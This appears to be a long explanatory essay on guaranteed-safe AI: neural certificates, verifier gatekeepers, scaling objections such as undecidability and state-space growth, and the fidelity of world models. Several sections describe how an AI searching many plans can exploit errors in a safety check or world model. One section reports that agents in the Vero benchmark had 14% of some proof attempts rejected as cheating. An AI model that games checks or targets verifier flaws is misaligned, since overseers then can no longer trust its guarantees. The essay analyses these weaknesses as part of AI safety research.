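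Verifying a network is easier when there are trusted equations to compare it with. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes methods that replace a complicated model with a simpler one, which may be learned, and then tighten the specification to allow for the difference. For instance, if a simplified tank model never gets the next level wrong by more than 1 unit, proving that the predicted level stays between 11 and 89 from any permitted starting level is enough to show that the level in the complicated model stays between 10 and 90. This works only if somebody already has the complicated model, so it can't be used when the network has learned from data about something that nobody has equations for, such as an economy or an ecosystem.

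Nobody has to verify a language model that only drafts the world model as a readable program for experts to audit, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. The program might still be wrong, and they name accurate prediction as one of the main difficulties. But experts can read the program and object to a particular line, which they can hardly do with a million weights.

### A learned concept in the specification

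Level 4 on the scale of specifications allows a formal rule to contain a trained network. A factory might require that a blade never spins while a person is within two metres, with an image classifier deciding what counts as a person. The ideal proof would show that the classifier agrees with human judgement in every situation the world model can produce, but it would need a formal definition of a person, and none exists. If one did, the designer could put it in the rule and drop the classifier. A verifier may be able to show that small changes to the input don't change the classifier's answer, but this doesn't show that the answer is correct.

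The AI can also make such a classifier less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track human judgement well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A gatekeeper can cause this by accident if it lets an AI keep submitting plans until one passes. When most of the plans are dangerous, those that pass may be mostly ones that the classifier wrongly judges safe.

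The designer can often avoid the problem by using a cruder concept. If the blade must stop whenever any object comes within two metres, a laser scanner can apply the rule without recognising people, though the blade will also stop for cats and cardboard boxes. Concepts like "harmful advice" have no such substitute, so a specification that uses them would have to contain a network or stay informal.

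### Networks that serve as proofs

A network can also be part of the proof. In a neural certificate, a trained network V assigns a number to every state, and the proof depends on how this number changes as the system moves.

The two-unit controller for the tank has a simple certificate:

V(h) = ReLU(h − 55) + ReLU(45 − h).

V is the distance from the current level to the range between 45 and 55. At each step the model allows, V either falls by at least 2 or reaches 0, and once it is 0 it stays there. The permitted levels, from 10 to 90, are exactly those where V is at most 35. Since V never rises, the level never leaves the permitted range. Since V starts at 35 or less, the level reaches the range between 45 and 55 within 18 steps. Proving all this only requires checking a single step from each state, rather than following long sequences of demands.

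For more complicated systems, people usually can't guess a suitable V, so they train a network to serve as V. Abate, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a sample of states. The verifier then searches all the states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, it sends that state back to the learner as a new training example. If it shows that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

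A neural certificate still requires network verification. The learner can make any number of mistakes during training, but the finished network has to be right everywhere, because the system could escape from a single state where V rises.

Random disturbances make the conditions more complicated, because V may sometimes rise by chance. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, give conditions for a system that has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region and then stay in the target. With one choice of numbers that gives a 90% guarantee, the conditions are:

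- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 10 in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, V falls on average, at some minimum rate, wherever it is at most 10.
- Every state where V is at most 0.9 lies inside the target.
- Inside the target, V also falls on average wherever it is between 0.09 and 10.

The 90% comes from a fact about gambling. If a gambler starts with £1, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds, the chance of ever holding £10 is at most 1 in 10. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less and has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10 before the system settles in the target, so the system has at least a 90% chance of getting there safely. The last two conditions also give at least a 90% chance of staying there, since 0.09 is a tenth of 0.9.

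Neustroev and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold near the upright position despite random disturbances. The system's state consists of the pendulum's angle and speed. The controller and certificate are both networks with two hidden layers, of 64 units each in the controller and 32 each in the certificate. The verifier divided the states into a grid of 400 by 400 cells and passed each cell's range of states through the networks to bound their outputs, splitting cells further where the bounds were too loose. Each verification took about 15 seconds on a laptop, and a training run needed about three.

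Verification gets harder as the number of state variables grows. A grid of 400 divisions has 160,000 cells for two variables but about 4 × 10¹⁵ for six, the number in the simplified aircraft model. Better methods can use far fewer cells, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. Giacobbe's non-profit, Zeroth Research, has £1.17 million from ARIA to develop such certificates. Its Manifund project page, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, calls this "curse of dimensionality" the project's biggest challenge. The certificates are small for the same reason. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) put the limit for exact solvers at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers.

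Small networks can still be used to prove a lot. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) verified computer hardware designs using certificates with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. The designs contained no networks, so the certificate was the only network involved. A typical rule was that a buffer keeps filling and emptying forever. The certificate's number had to fall whenever the circuit took a step towards breaking the rule forever, and could not rise on any other step. The number can't keep falling forever, so the circuit can't break the rule forever.

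This method solved 180 of 194 problems within five hours each, while the best commercial tool solved 156. In all but four cases, the solver found no error in a certificate that had passed training. The researchers also converted the certificates to whole-number arithmetic before checking them, which avoids the rounding errors that affect other verifiers. The method failed on all ten versions of one design because training stalled.

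Certificates are probably the least worrying use of a neural network, since the designer can make the network small enough for the solver to check. A formula sometimes works instead, and the 2024 drone benchmark used a quadratic function. If training fails, the designer has no proof, but a sound solver won't accept a false one. Abate also mentions work that handles larger systems by replacing the solver with a statistical estimate, but this gives up the proof, which is the main reason for having a certificate.

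### Turning a network into code

The two-unit controller for the tank is easy to rewrite as a program that an engineer can check without knowing what a ReLU is. The program sets the inflow to 10 if the level is below 45, to 0 if it is above 55, and to 55 minus the level otherwise.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to do this for AI in general. They argue that neural networks are much better than other methods at learning, but that ordinary software can run the learned algorithm about as efficiently. So one would train a network, extract the algorithm it has learned, write it as code and verify the code. If the code then replaces the network, it only has to meet the specification, even if the network would sometimes have behaved differently. If the network keeps running and the code only explains it, somebody also has to prove that the two match.

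So far researchers have done this only for simple algorithms or small parts of larger models. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents an automatic method for turning simple algorithms learned by neural networks into Python programs, and calls it a "modest first step". *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2. It replaces selected attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, with programs, and then adjusts the rest of the model in a restricted way so that it can't learn to bypass those programs. The paper verifies one small circuit, which closes quotation marks, on 1,280 prompts. That is few enough to test one by one, so the result is mainly a demonstration of the method.

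Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need at least human-level general intelligence to turn all of its own knowledge into code. They hope that other AI systems with full access to the network could do this instead. Converting a controller or a certificate may take much less intelligence, because the network is small and often computes something fairly simple. Perception networks look much harder to convert. Boeing trained TaxiNet to find the centreline because nobody knew how to write a short program that finds it in every kind of light. A long program full of learned numbers might be no easier to verify than TaxiNet itself.

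## Which scaling objections survive the correct reading?

Critics give at least six reasons why proofs about advanced AI won't scale: the networks have too many parameters, verifying them is NP-hard, computers round their numbers, no algorithm can decide what an arbitrary program will do, the world has too many possible states, and experts need years to write a formal proof. Some of these objections are much weaker when a gatekeeper is placed between the network and the world, but the number of possible states matters more.

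### Parameters and rounding errors

The number of parameters matters only for networks inside the guarantee, such as one that reads the tank's gauge. The network that proposes inflows can be any size, because the gatekeeper checks only the inflow.

The same distinction applies to rounding errors. The gatekeeper receives the network's actual output, with any rounding already included, so it blocks unsafe inflows even from the networks that Szász and colleagues built, which behave differently on different hardware. The gatekeeper's own arithmetic could still go wrong if a sum slightly above 90 came out as exactly 90. A designer can prevent this by counting in whole thousandths of a unit, which computers add exactly. For a more complicated world model, the verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which widens the ranges slightly but never excludes the true value.

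### NP-hardness

Katz and colleagues proved their hardness result for networks, but world models can be just as hard to verify. Suppose n pedestrians stand at a crossing, and each may step out or stay put. Take any 3-SAT formula with n yes-or-no variables, and let a very contrived world model count the outcome as an accident exactly when the pedestrians' choices make the formula true. To prove that no accident can happen, the verifier has to show that the formula has no solution.

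Anyone can show that an accident is possible by listing who steps out. Proving that no combination of people stepping out leads to an accident may take a far longer argument. Most complexity theorists believe that for some formulas even the shortest proof is impractically long, in which case a better AI prover wouldn't help.

Real accidents rarely depend on a complicated combination of everyone's choices, and designers have some control over which problems the verifier has to solve. If the rule is that a car must stay two metres from every pedestrian, the verifier can check the pedestrians one at a time. When a hard case comes up, a sound verifier runs out of time and the backup controller takes over. NP-hardness can therefore make a gatekeeper reject safe actions, but it can't make it pass a dangerous one. Rejecting safe actions is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than the objection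 suggests.

### Undecidability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

For any program P, we can write a tank controller that keeps the level near 50 while running P in the background. If P ever stops, the controller opens the valve fully and leaves it open, so the tank floods if and only if P stops. A verifier that gave the right answer for every such controller would solve Turing's halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

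This objection fails against guaranteed-safe AI. The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but a gatekeeper can reject any program it can't verify. Omohundro argues in his reply to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. They could write the tank's controller in a language without open-ended loops, or accept only programs that come with a proof.

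AI agents already do something similar. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write whole software projects and prove that the projects met their specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to work with the original algorithms.

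Engineers can't redesign the rest of the world, however. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, one commenter imagined trying to prove that no series of innocent-looking requests from a program will ever trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The commenter argued that it is possible to prove the program itself behaves as intended, but that proving it harmless to everyone else's software would require a model of all that software. A designer could avoid this problem by cutting the program off from the internet, if the program can do its job offline.

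### From weights to world variables

The scaling objection about the growth of the state space survives best. Suppose a verifier divides the tank's level into 100 cells and checks each one. With several tanks, it would have to check every combination of cells, so each new tank would multiply the number of combinations by 100. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion combinations per second.

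| Variables in the world model | Combinations | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | Under a microsecond |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

This calculation doesn't include the network's parameters. A gatekeeper lets the verifier ignore a trillion weights, but the verifier must account for the variables that describe the world, and ten of those are already too many for this method. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one and a half more variables.

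A single drone's motion can be described with twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Including a pedestrian's position and velocity adds four more, which multiplies the number of combinations by 100 million if each variable can take 100 values.

A grid is the crudest method, though. The gatekeeper's two inequalities for the tank cover every level between 10 and 90 with one line of algebra and no cells. The practical question is how often verifiers can find such shortcuts for larger world models.

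### Leaving variables out

One way to save work is abstraction, which means replacing a detailed model with a simpler over-approximation of it. Suppose the water that reaches the tank depends on the pressure in the main, the temperature and the wear on the valve. With those three variables and the level, the grid has 10⁸ combinations. A modeller could instead leave them out and say that an inflow setting of a delivers anything from 0.9a to a. The gatekeeper then passes a if

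h + a − 2 ≤ 90 and h + 0.9a − 6 ≥ 10.

The model again has only one variable, but the AI loses some freedom. At a level of 12, it now has to ask for at least 4.45 units, where 4 was enough before. Someone also has to justify the 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate.

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, two participants disagreed about how much abstraction can reduce the modelling required. A supporter pointed out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. A sceptic replied that the variables in a safety specification may depend on almost anything else, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the whole world.

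I think each is right about different specifications. The outside world affects the tank's level only through the inflow and the demand, both of which have limits. Whether a piece of advice harms someone doesn't depend on just a few limited quantities like these.

### Splitting the system into parts

Decomposition can reduce the work far more. Suppose one pump supplies ten tanks and can deliver 80 units per step in total. With 100 cells per tank, a grid over all ten levels has 10²⁰ cells. The designer could instead give each tank a fixed share of up to 8 units. Each tank's backup would then add 8 units when the level is at 50 or below, which raises it by 2 to 6, and add nothing when the level is above 50, which lowers it by 2 to 6. This backup keeps the tank safe whatever happens to the other nine, so the verifier can check the tanks separately, using 10 × 100 = 1,000 cells.

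The fixed share acts as a contract, a promise that each part keeps so that the proofs about the other parts hold. Contracts can waste capacity. Suppose the pump delivers only 55 units, but people never draw more than 50 from all the tanks together. If every tank starts at 50, the pump can always replace what each one lost in the previous step, so all ten stay safe. With fixed shares of 5.5 units, a tank that loses 6 at every step slowly drains, so the proof that treats each tank separately fails even though the system as a whole is safe.

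Decomposition also requires stating what each part must do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some AI components have no formal specification, and they recommend methods from Seshia's work that infer contracts between components automatically. These methods may help with a controller, but probably not with a network that reads camera images.

### Checking only the near future

At each step, the tank's level can fall by at most 6 units or rise by at most 8, whatever the AI does. Starting from 50, it will be between 20 and 90 after five steps. So the AI could choose any five inflows without a check in between, as long as the verifier checks again afterwards.

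A short horizon can also reduce the number of states to check. The verifier can start from the current state and follow only the states reachable in the next few steps, which may be a tiny part of the 10²⁰ combinations of ten variables. Mehmood and colleagues' module checked its seven robots so quickly partly because it worked outwards from where they were.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. They expect this to make verification easier, but each period has to end in a state with a safe fallback.

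### The largest systems so far

Recent test problems for physical systems with learned controllers are still about as small as the six-variable aircraft in the FABRIC tests. Verifiers can handle many more variables when the equations are linear, but the equations for aircraft, chemical plants and crowds are usually nonlinear.

The numbers are far larger for computer programs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). The code runs on a 64-bit Arm processor. Even without counting memory, the processor's 31 general-purpose registers can hold about 10⁵⁹⁷ different combinations of values, too many for any grid to cover.

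The proof relied on both abstraction and decomposition. About 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the processor's instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the basic cryptographic operations enter the proof as contracts, so the agents didn't have to prove anything about their internal workings.

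The number of states alone is a poor measure of how hard a system is to verify. Processors are easier than their state count suggests because each instruction changes only a few things, by an exact rule that the designers wrote down. People also build software in separate parts, while weather, traffic and human bodies divide into parts far less cleanly. Among Dalrymple and colleagues' applications, the state-space objection is therefore weak against the code translator and strong against the climate agent.

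### Models too costly to run

The sceptic in the online discussion also argued that if a world model is too detailed to run on many inputs, it will be very hard to prove anything about its predictions.

This isn't true of every model. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10³⁰ one by one would never finish on any real computer, yet a short induction proves that the answer is n(n + 1)/2, where n = 10³⁰. The proof is easy because every step of the program is like the last. Computer scientists have also proved that for some computations, no method gets the result much faster than running them.

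Detailed simulations of living things look much more like the second kind. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell made up of 2 billion atoms. A verifier would have to cover every possible starting condition, rather than run such a simulation once, and nobody knows a formula that would let it skip the steps in between.

The argument is strongest against world models derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues name the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying them as a main challenge. They propose building such models in layers, just as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. But this would require proving that each layer covers the one below. By one commenter's rough estimate, simulations that start from quarks can handle about two protons or neutrons,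 while an oxygen nucleus has sixteen.

Engineers usually get their higher-level models from measurements instead. Ammann's proposed check on viral proteins would also need laboratory evidence that a virus can't infect people without those proteins. Such a model may take little compute to run and be easy to prove things about, so the objection about compute no longer applies. But whether the model matches reality depends on experiments, which a proof can't replace.

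### The labour of writing proofs

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, even fairly simple proofs about software took specialists a great deal of work. Tom's Hardware reports that seL4, the verified core of an operating system, took 20 years and that CompCert, a verified compiler, took six. These figures are probably in person-years.

The Signal proof took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri as saying that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. The researchers also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the altered version was insecure, which is good evidence that the specifications can distinguish sound code from faulty code.

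The project had some advantages. It covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, which leaves out much of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation helped, and that Google hasn't disclosed the project's cost.

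A second project suggests that the method works on more than one carefully chosen program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) says that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests widely used software. Their programmers presumably didn't write them with proofs in mind. Omohundro's answer to undecidability was that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, but verification may also work on software that wasn't designed for it.

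AI agents can also make existing programs faster and prove that the new versions are equivalent to the old ones, as in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026). The code translator would need the same kind of proof, but for two versions in different languages.

*Vero* reports more mixed results. Its benchmark has 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, and each agent had 90 minutes per project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it couldn't prove tended to depend on facts about the whole project, which the agent had to discover and prove first. Ye and colleagues count only completed projects as successes, because an unproved specification may hide a bug. Stronger models and more time would probably raise the score, but a project with a high percentage of proved specifications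 may still be far from a complete guarantee.

Even so, the labour objection has mostly failed for software. It was the most practical of the six objections in 2024, and it has weakened the most since then.

### Dickson's fourth challenge

Dickson anticipated some of this in the fourth challenge of his essay, which accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving. He argues that building the models and writing the specifications is harder, and that AI won't give major help with that before superintelligence arrives, which would be too late. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and formal proof, so he doubts that adding many more workers with human-level ability would change much.

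Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast turned out to be too cautious. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and doesn't yet understand every argument in it.

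The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the same proof language that DeepMind used for Signal. The community around Lean certified it within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it carefully.
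- The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the files prove is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step of the proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

This strongly supports the division of labour that guaranteed-safe AI depends on, in which people have to trust only the checker. Some of the precautions would also help against a hostile AI. The checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

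Checking was also far quicker than finding the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese report, says one checker took about 28 minutes and another just over 3 minutes. That is quick enough for approving a program before its release, but 3 minutes is too long for decisions such as when a car should brake. A gatekeeper that acts in real time therefore still needs short proofs or simple checks.

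Dickson's argument about hours of expert work now looks weak, at least for proofs. People had also spent decades on the Riemann hypothesis and software verification, and AI still made a large difference.

Proofs, however, can be checked much faster than most models. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes how AI systems learn to write Lean by trial and error. Lean checks each attempt almost immediately, so the systems can make a huge number of them. Someone who builds a model of an ecosystem may have to wait years to find out whether its predictions were right. AI could speed up the drafting of such a model, but it wouldn't shorten that wait.

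Dickson is also partly wrong about modelling. Before proving anything about Signal, the AI agents wrote formal descriptions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux. AI models also helped the researchers turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI therefore gave major help with models and specifications before superintelligence. But the agents modelled only systems that people had designed and documented in detail, so these results don't show that AI can do the same for the human body or a power market.

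### What the proofs take for granted

The premises of the Riemann proof are only the definitions behind one well-known statement and the three basic axioms that Lean normally allows. The Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to take on trust, according to Libnanews. That is one line of premises for every 250 lines of proof, so AI has taken over the great majority of the writing. But the premises are still as long as a substantial program, and Lean can't check whether they accurately describe a real Arm processor or what Signal's users need.

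Software can find some mistakes in premises. In *Vero*, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. In the tank example, this method would catch a pair of rules that require the level to stay above 50 and the inflow to stay at 0. It wouldn't catch a specification that only requires the level to stay below 90, which a controller can meet by letting the tank run dry. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that a specification is complete or matches what people intended.

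An AI prover may also add its own premises. If an agent could assume whatever it liked, it could prove anything, so the graders in *Vero* accept only axioms from an approved list and look for other tricks. On the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, the graders rejected 14% of its attempts as cheating. Guaranteed-safe AI would need to be equally strict about changes to the world model, because an agent that can't prove that the tank is safe when demand reaches 6 could easily prove it safe in a model where demand never exceeds 5.

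Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now co-runs &Truth, a company that uses AI to verify software. Metz notes that this work also requires someone to first specify how the program should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

If the description of the Arm processor gave one instruction the wrong effect, Lean would still accept all 6.5 million lines. An engineer could find the mistake by running that instruction on a real chip, which takes less than a microsecond. Finding a similar mistake in a model of how a new drug affects people could require a clinical trial.

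## How wrong can the world model be before the guarantee fails?

One small error in the world model is enough to break the guarantee if it makes a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the tank is at 90 and the AI proposes an inflow of 2. In the world model, demand is at least 2 units, so the gatekeeper calculates that the level can't go above 90 and passes the action. If everyone in town has turned off their taps, demand is 0 and the level reaches 92. The proof contains no mistake, and a faster or more capable verifier would have passed the same action.

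Some much larger errors do no harm. With the tank at 50, demand could jump to 20, far outside the model, and the level would still end up between 30 and 40. The guarantee depends on the model's fidelity, which is how well it covers the real-world behavior relevant to the specification. Doubts about fidelity are the most serious objection to guaranteed-safe AI because they apply to the proposal as Dalrymple and colleagues wrote it, including the gatekeeper.

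### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification that is supposed to ensure them, the implementation, and reality. All formal methods struggle with the gaps between these levels. He thinks guaranteed-safe AI has "just moved [the problem of safety] around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't happen.

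He is right that the problem has moved, but the move may be an improvement, because people can check a readable model. A plumber can dispute the claim that demand is between 2 and 6, or test it with a flow meter. The move gains little if the world model is a black box or describes something nobody understands.

Threat modelling is part of building a world model more than an alternative to proof. A modeller who asks what could push demand out of its range is already doing it, and the code translator that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch includes an explicit threat model in its world model. The proof then adds assurance that the listed threats can't combine in a way nobody noticed, but it doesn't cover threats that nobody listed.

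### Symbols, complexity and initial conditions

Dickson makes the same complaint in more detail in the first three of his essay's five challenges. He first points out that safety depends on what happens in the world, while proofs are about systems of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

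This is true of every proof about a physical object, including those that engineers rely on. Omohundro answers, in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that engineers design systems so that simple models describe them well. Semiconductor specialists, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. The tank's owners could similarly fit an outlet that can't pass more than 6 units per step and a drain that always takes at least 2. The model would then depend on two pieces of plumbing, which are easier to test than a town's habits. But nobody can redesign an economy or an immune system to fit a simple model in this way.

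Dickson's second challenge is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. His main examples are new viruses and a chatbot that produces misinformation. The chatbot's reply might end up in a social media post, a political speech or an email to a stranger, so the modeller can't know in advance which parts of the world, or whose minds, to include. Ammann largely concedes the chatbot example and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. It suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

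The third challenge is that a model also needs data about the starting state of whatever it describes. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow conservatively for the remaining uncertainty.

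Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. The tank example supports this. If the gauge is broken and the level could be anywhere from 40 to 60, an inflow of 5 leads to a level between 39 and 63, which is safe whatever the true level was.

In a chaotic system, though, small uncertainties grow. If an uncertainty of 0.001 doubles at every step, it reaches about 1 after ten steps and more than 1,000 after twenty. A controller can prevent this by measuring again at each step, which is how people balance a broom on one hand. The challenge is therefore fairly weak against a gatekeeper that can correct its course, but much stronger when the verifier would have to predict years of effects from a single set of measurements, as with a drug or a change to the climate.

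### Two bounds on the damage

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about accuracy partly with a formula. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is meant as a very simple example of how uncertainty about the model can enter the guarantee. The last column of the table is for a system that takes one step per minute for a year.

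| Chance per step that the model is wrong (ε) | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for 525,600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.00000002 | 99.998% | 99% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time can guarantee only a 37% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps, which is less than 17 hours at one step per minute. The true chance may be much higher, because the formula counts every error as a failure, and many errors are as harmless as the jump in demand at level 50.

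The formula can also overstate the probability of success, because it assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the safe conclusion is the weaker bound 1 − nε. For example, if the model is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random step, the chance of an error at any given step is 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 without one is zero. For ε = 0.00001, both formulas give about 99% over 1,000 steps.

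A different bound is useful when the model assigns probabilities that are slightly off. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event at the next step, for any state and action. If the chance of failure over n steps is p in the model, the real chance is at most

p + nδ.

The proof replaces the model with reality one step at a time. At first, all n steps follow the model and the chance of failure is p. Each replacement changes that chance by at most δ, so once every step follows reality, it has risen by at most nδ. If p is 0.1% and δ is 0.00001, the chance of failure over 1,000 steps is at most 1.1%. If δ is 0.001, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the proof no longer provides a guarantee.

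δ has to hold in every state the AI can bring about and for every action it can take there, so good average accuracy on past data is not enough. Suppose the town's engineers ran the tank by hand for ten years and never opened the valve beyond 6, and the model fits their records perfectly. Unknown to them, the valve sticks after it has been fully open and still lets in 3 units when it is next shut.

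If the network that outputs 10 for every reading is connected, the gatekeeper passes an inflow of 10 at a level of 82, and with a demand of 2 the tank reaches 90. The backup controller then shuts the valve, but 3 units leak in and people draw off 2, so the level rises to 91. δ was 0 in the conditions the engineers had recorded, but the network created conditions in which it was 1, the largest value possible.

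When Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, they point out that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations by itself. That is a good argument, and it counts equally against a world model fitted to past data.

### Searching for plans also finds the model's mistakes

The network in that example encountered the sticking valve by chance. An AI that compares many plans is much more likely to choose one that exploits an error in the world model.

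Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are safe and 9,900 are unsafe. The check passes all the safe plans and 1% of the unsafe ones, so it gives the right answer 99% of the time. It passes 199 plans, and 99 of them are unsafe. A plan chosen at random from those 199 would have almost a 50% chance of being unsafe.

The AI does worse than that if unsafe plans tend to score higher on its task, perhaps because they skip an expensive precaution. If the best of the 99 unsafe plans scores higher than the best of the 100 safe ones, the AI will choose an unsafe plan every time, even if it isn't hostile and doesn't represent the flaw in the check. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% would leave about one wrongly approved plan among the 10,000, but an AI that considered a million plans in the same proportions would again have about 99 wrongly approved plans to choose from.

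Joar Skalse, who led the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, acknowledges this problem in an example about chess. One could train a network to model the rules and use statistics to bound how often it is wrong. A verifier could then prove, relative to that model, that a chess AI can't lose within a certain number of moves. Skalse argues that this is much stronger evidence than having people play against the AI, since they may never think of the winning strategy. But the model will probably contain some errors, and the chess AI "might be targeting these errors". There are more than 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. A model that is wrong about one in a million is wrong about more than 10³⁸, and a strong chess player is very good at steering a game towards particular positions.

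When the AI is capable, soundness matters more than average accuracy. A sound check errs only by rejecting safe plans, so a longer search can't turn up an unsafe plan that passes.

### Cautious enough to be true, precise enough to be useful

Ammann's main reply to doubts about fidelity is that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. For the tank, this works well at first. The engineers can widen the range of demand so that it runs from 0 to 6. The gatekeeper then passes an inflow of a only if

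h + a ≤ 90 and h + a − 6 ≥ 10.

At a level of 85, the AI is now limited to 5 units, down from 7. The tighter limit is well worth it, because the model now covers a night when nobody turns on a tap, and the old backup controller still keeps the level in range.

Suppose a main could burst, so the engineers raise the upper limit on demand to 12. As before, demand that high rules out a permanent guarantee. The longest possible guarantee covers 35 steps, if the level starts at 80 and falls by 2 units at each step. The wider model is more likely to be true, but the guarantee is much weaker. At the extreme, a model in which anything can follow any action is certainly sound, but no useful action would ever pass, so the guarantee would be vacuous (true but useless).

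Sometimes the modeller can restore the guarantee by learning more. If the engineers know that demand can reach 12 in one step but never exceeds 30 over any five steps in a row, the old backup keeps the tank safe indefinitely from any starting level between 14 and 90. Two steps of maximum demand lower the level by 4 units, but total demand over the next three steps can then be at most 6, so the valve makes up the loss. With a nondeterministic model, the engineers don't have to predict demand exactly, but they still have to find out something true and fairly specific about it.

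In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be useful in this way. That is too strong as a general statement, since Mehmood and colleagues' decision module allowed for errors in sensing and movement and still let seven simulated robots do their work. But Hatfield-Dodds may well be right about systems that depend on human behaviour.

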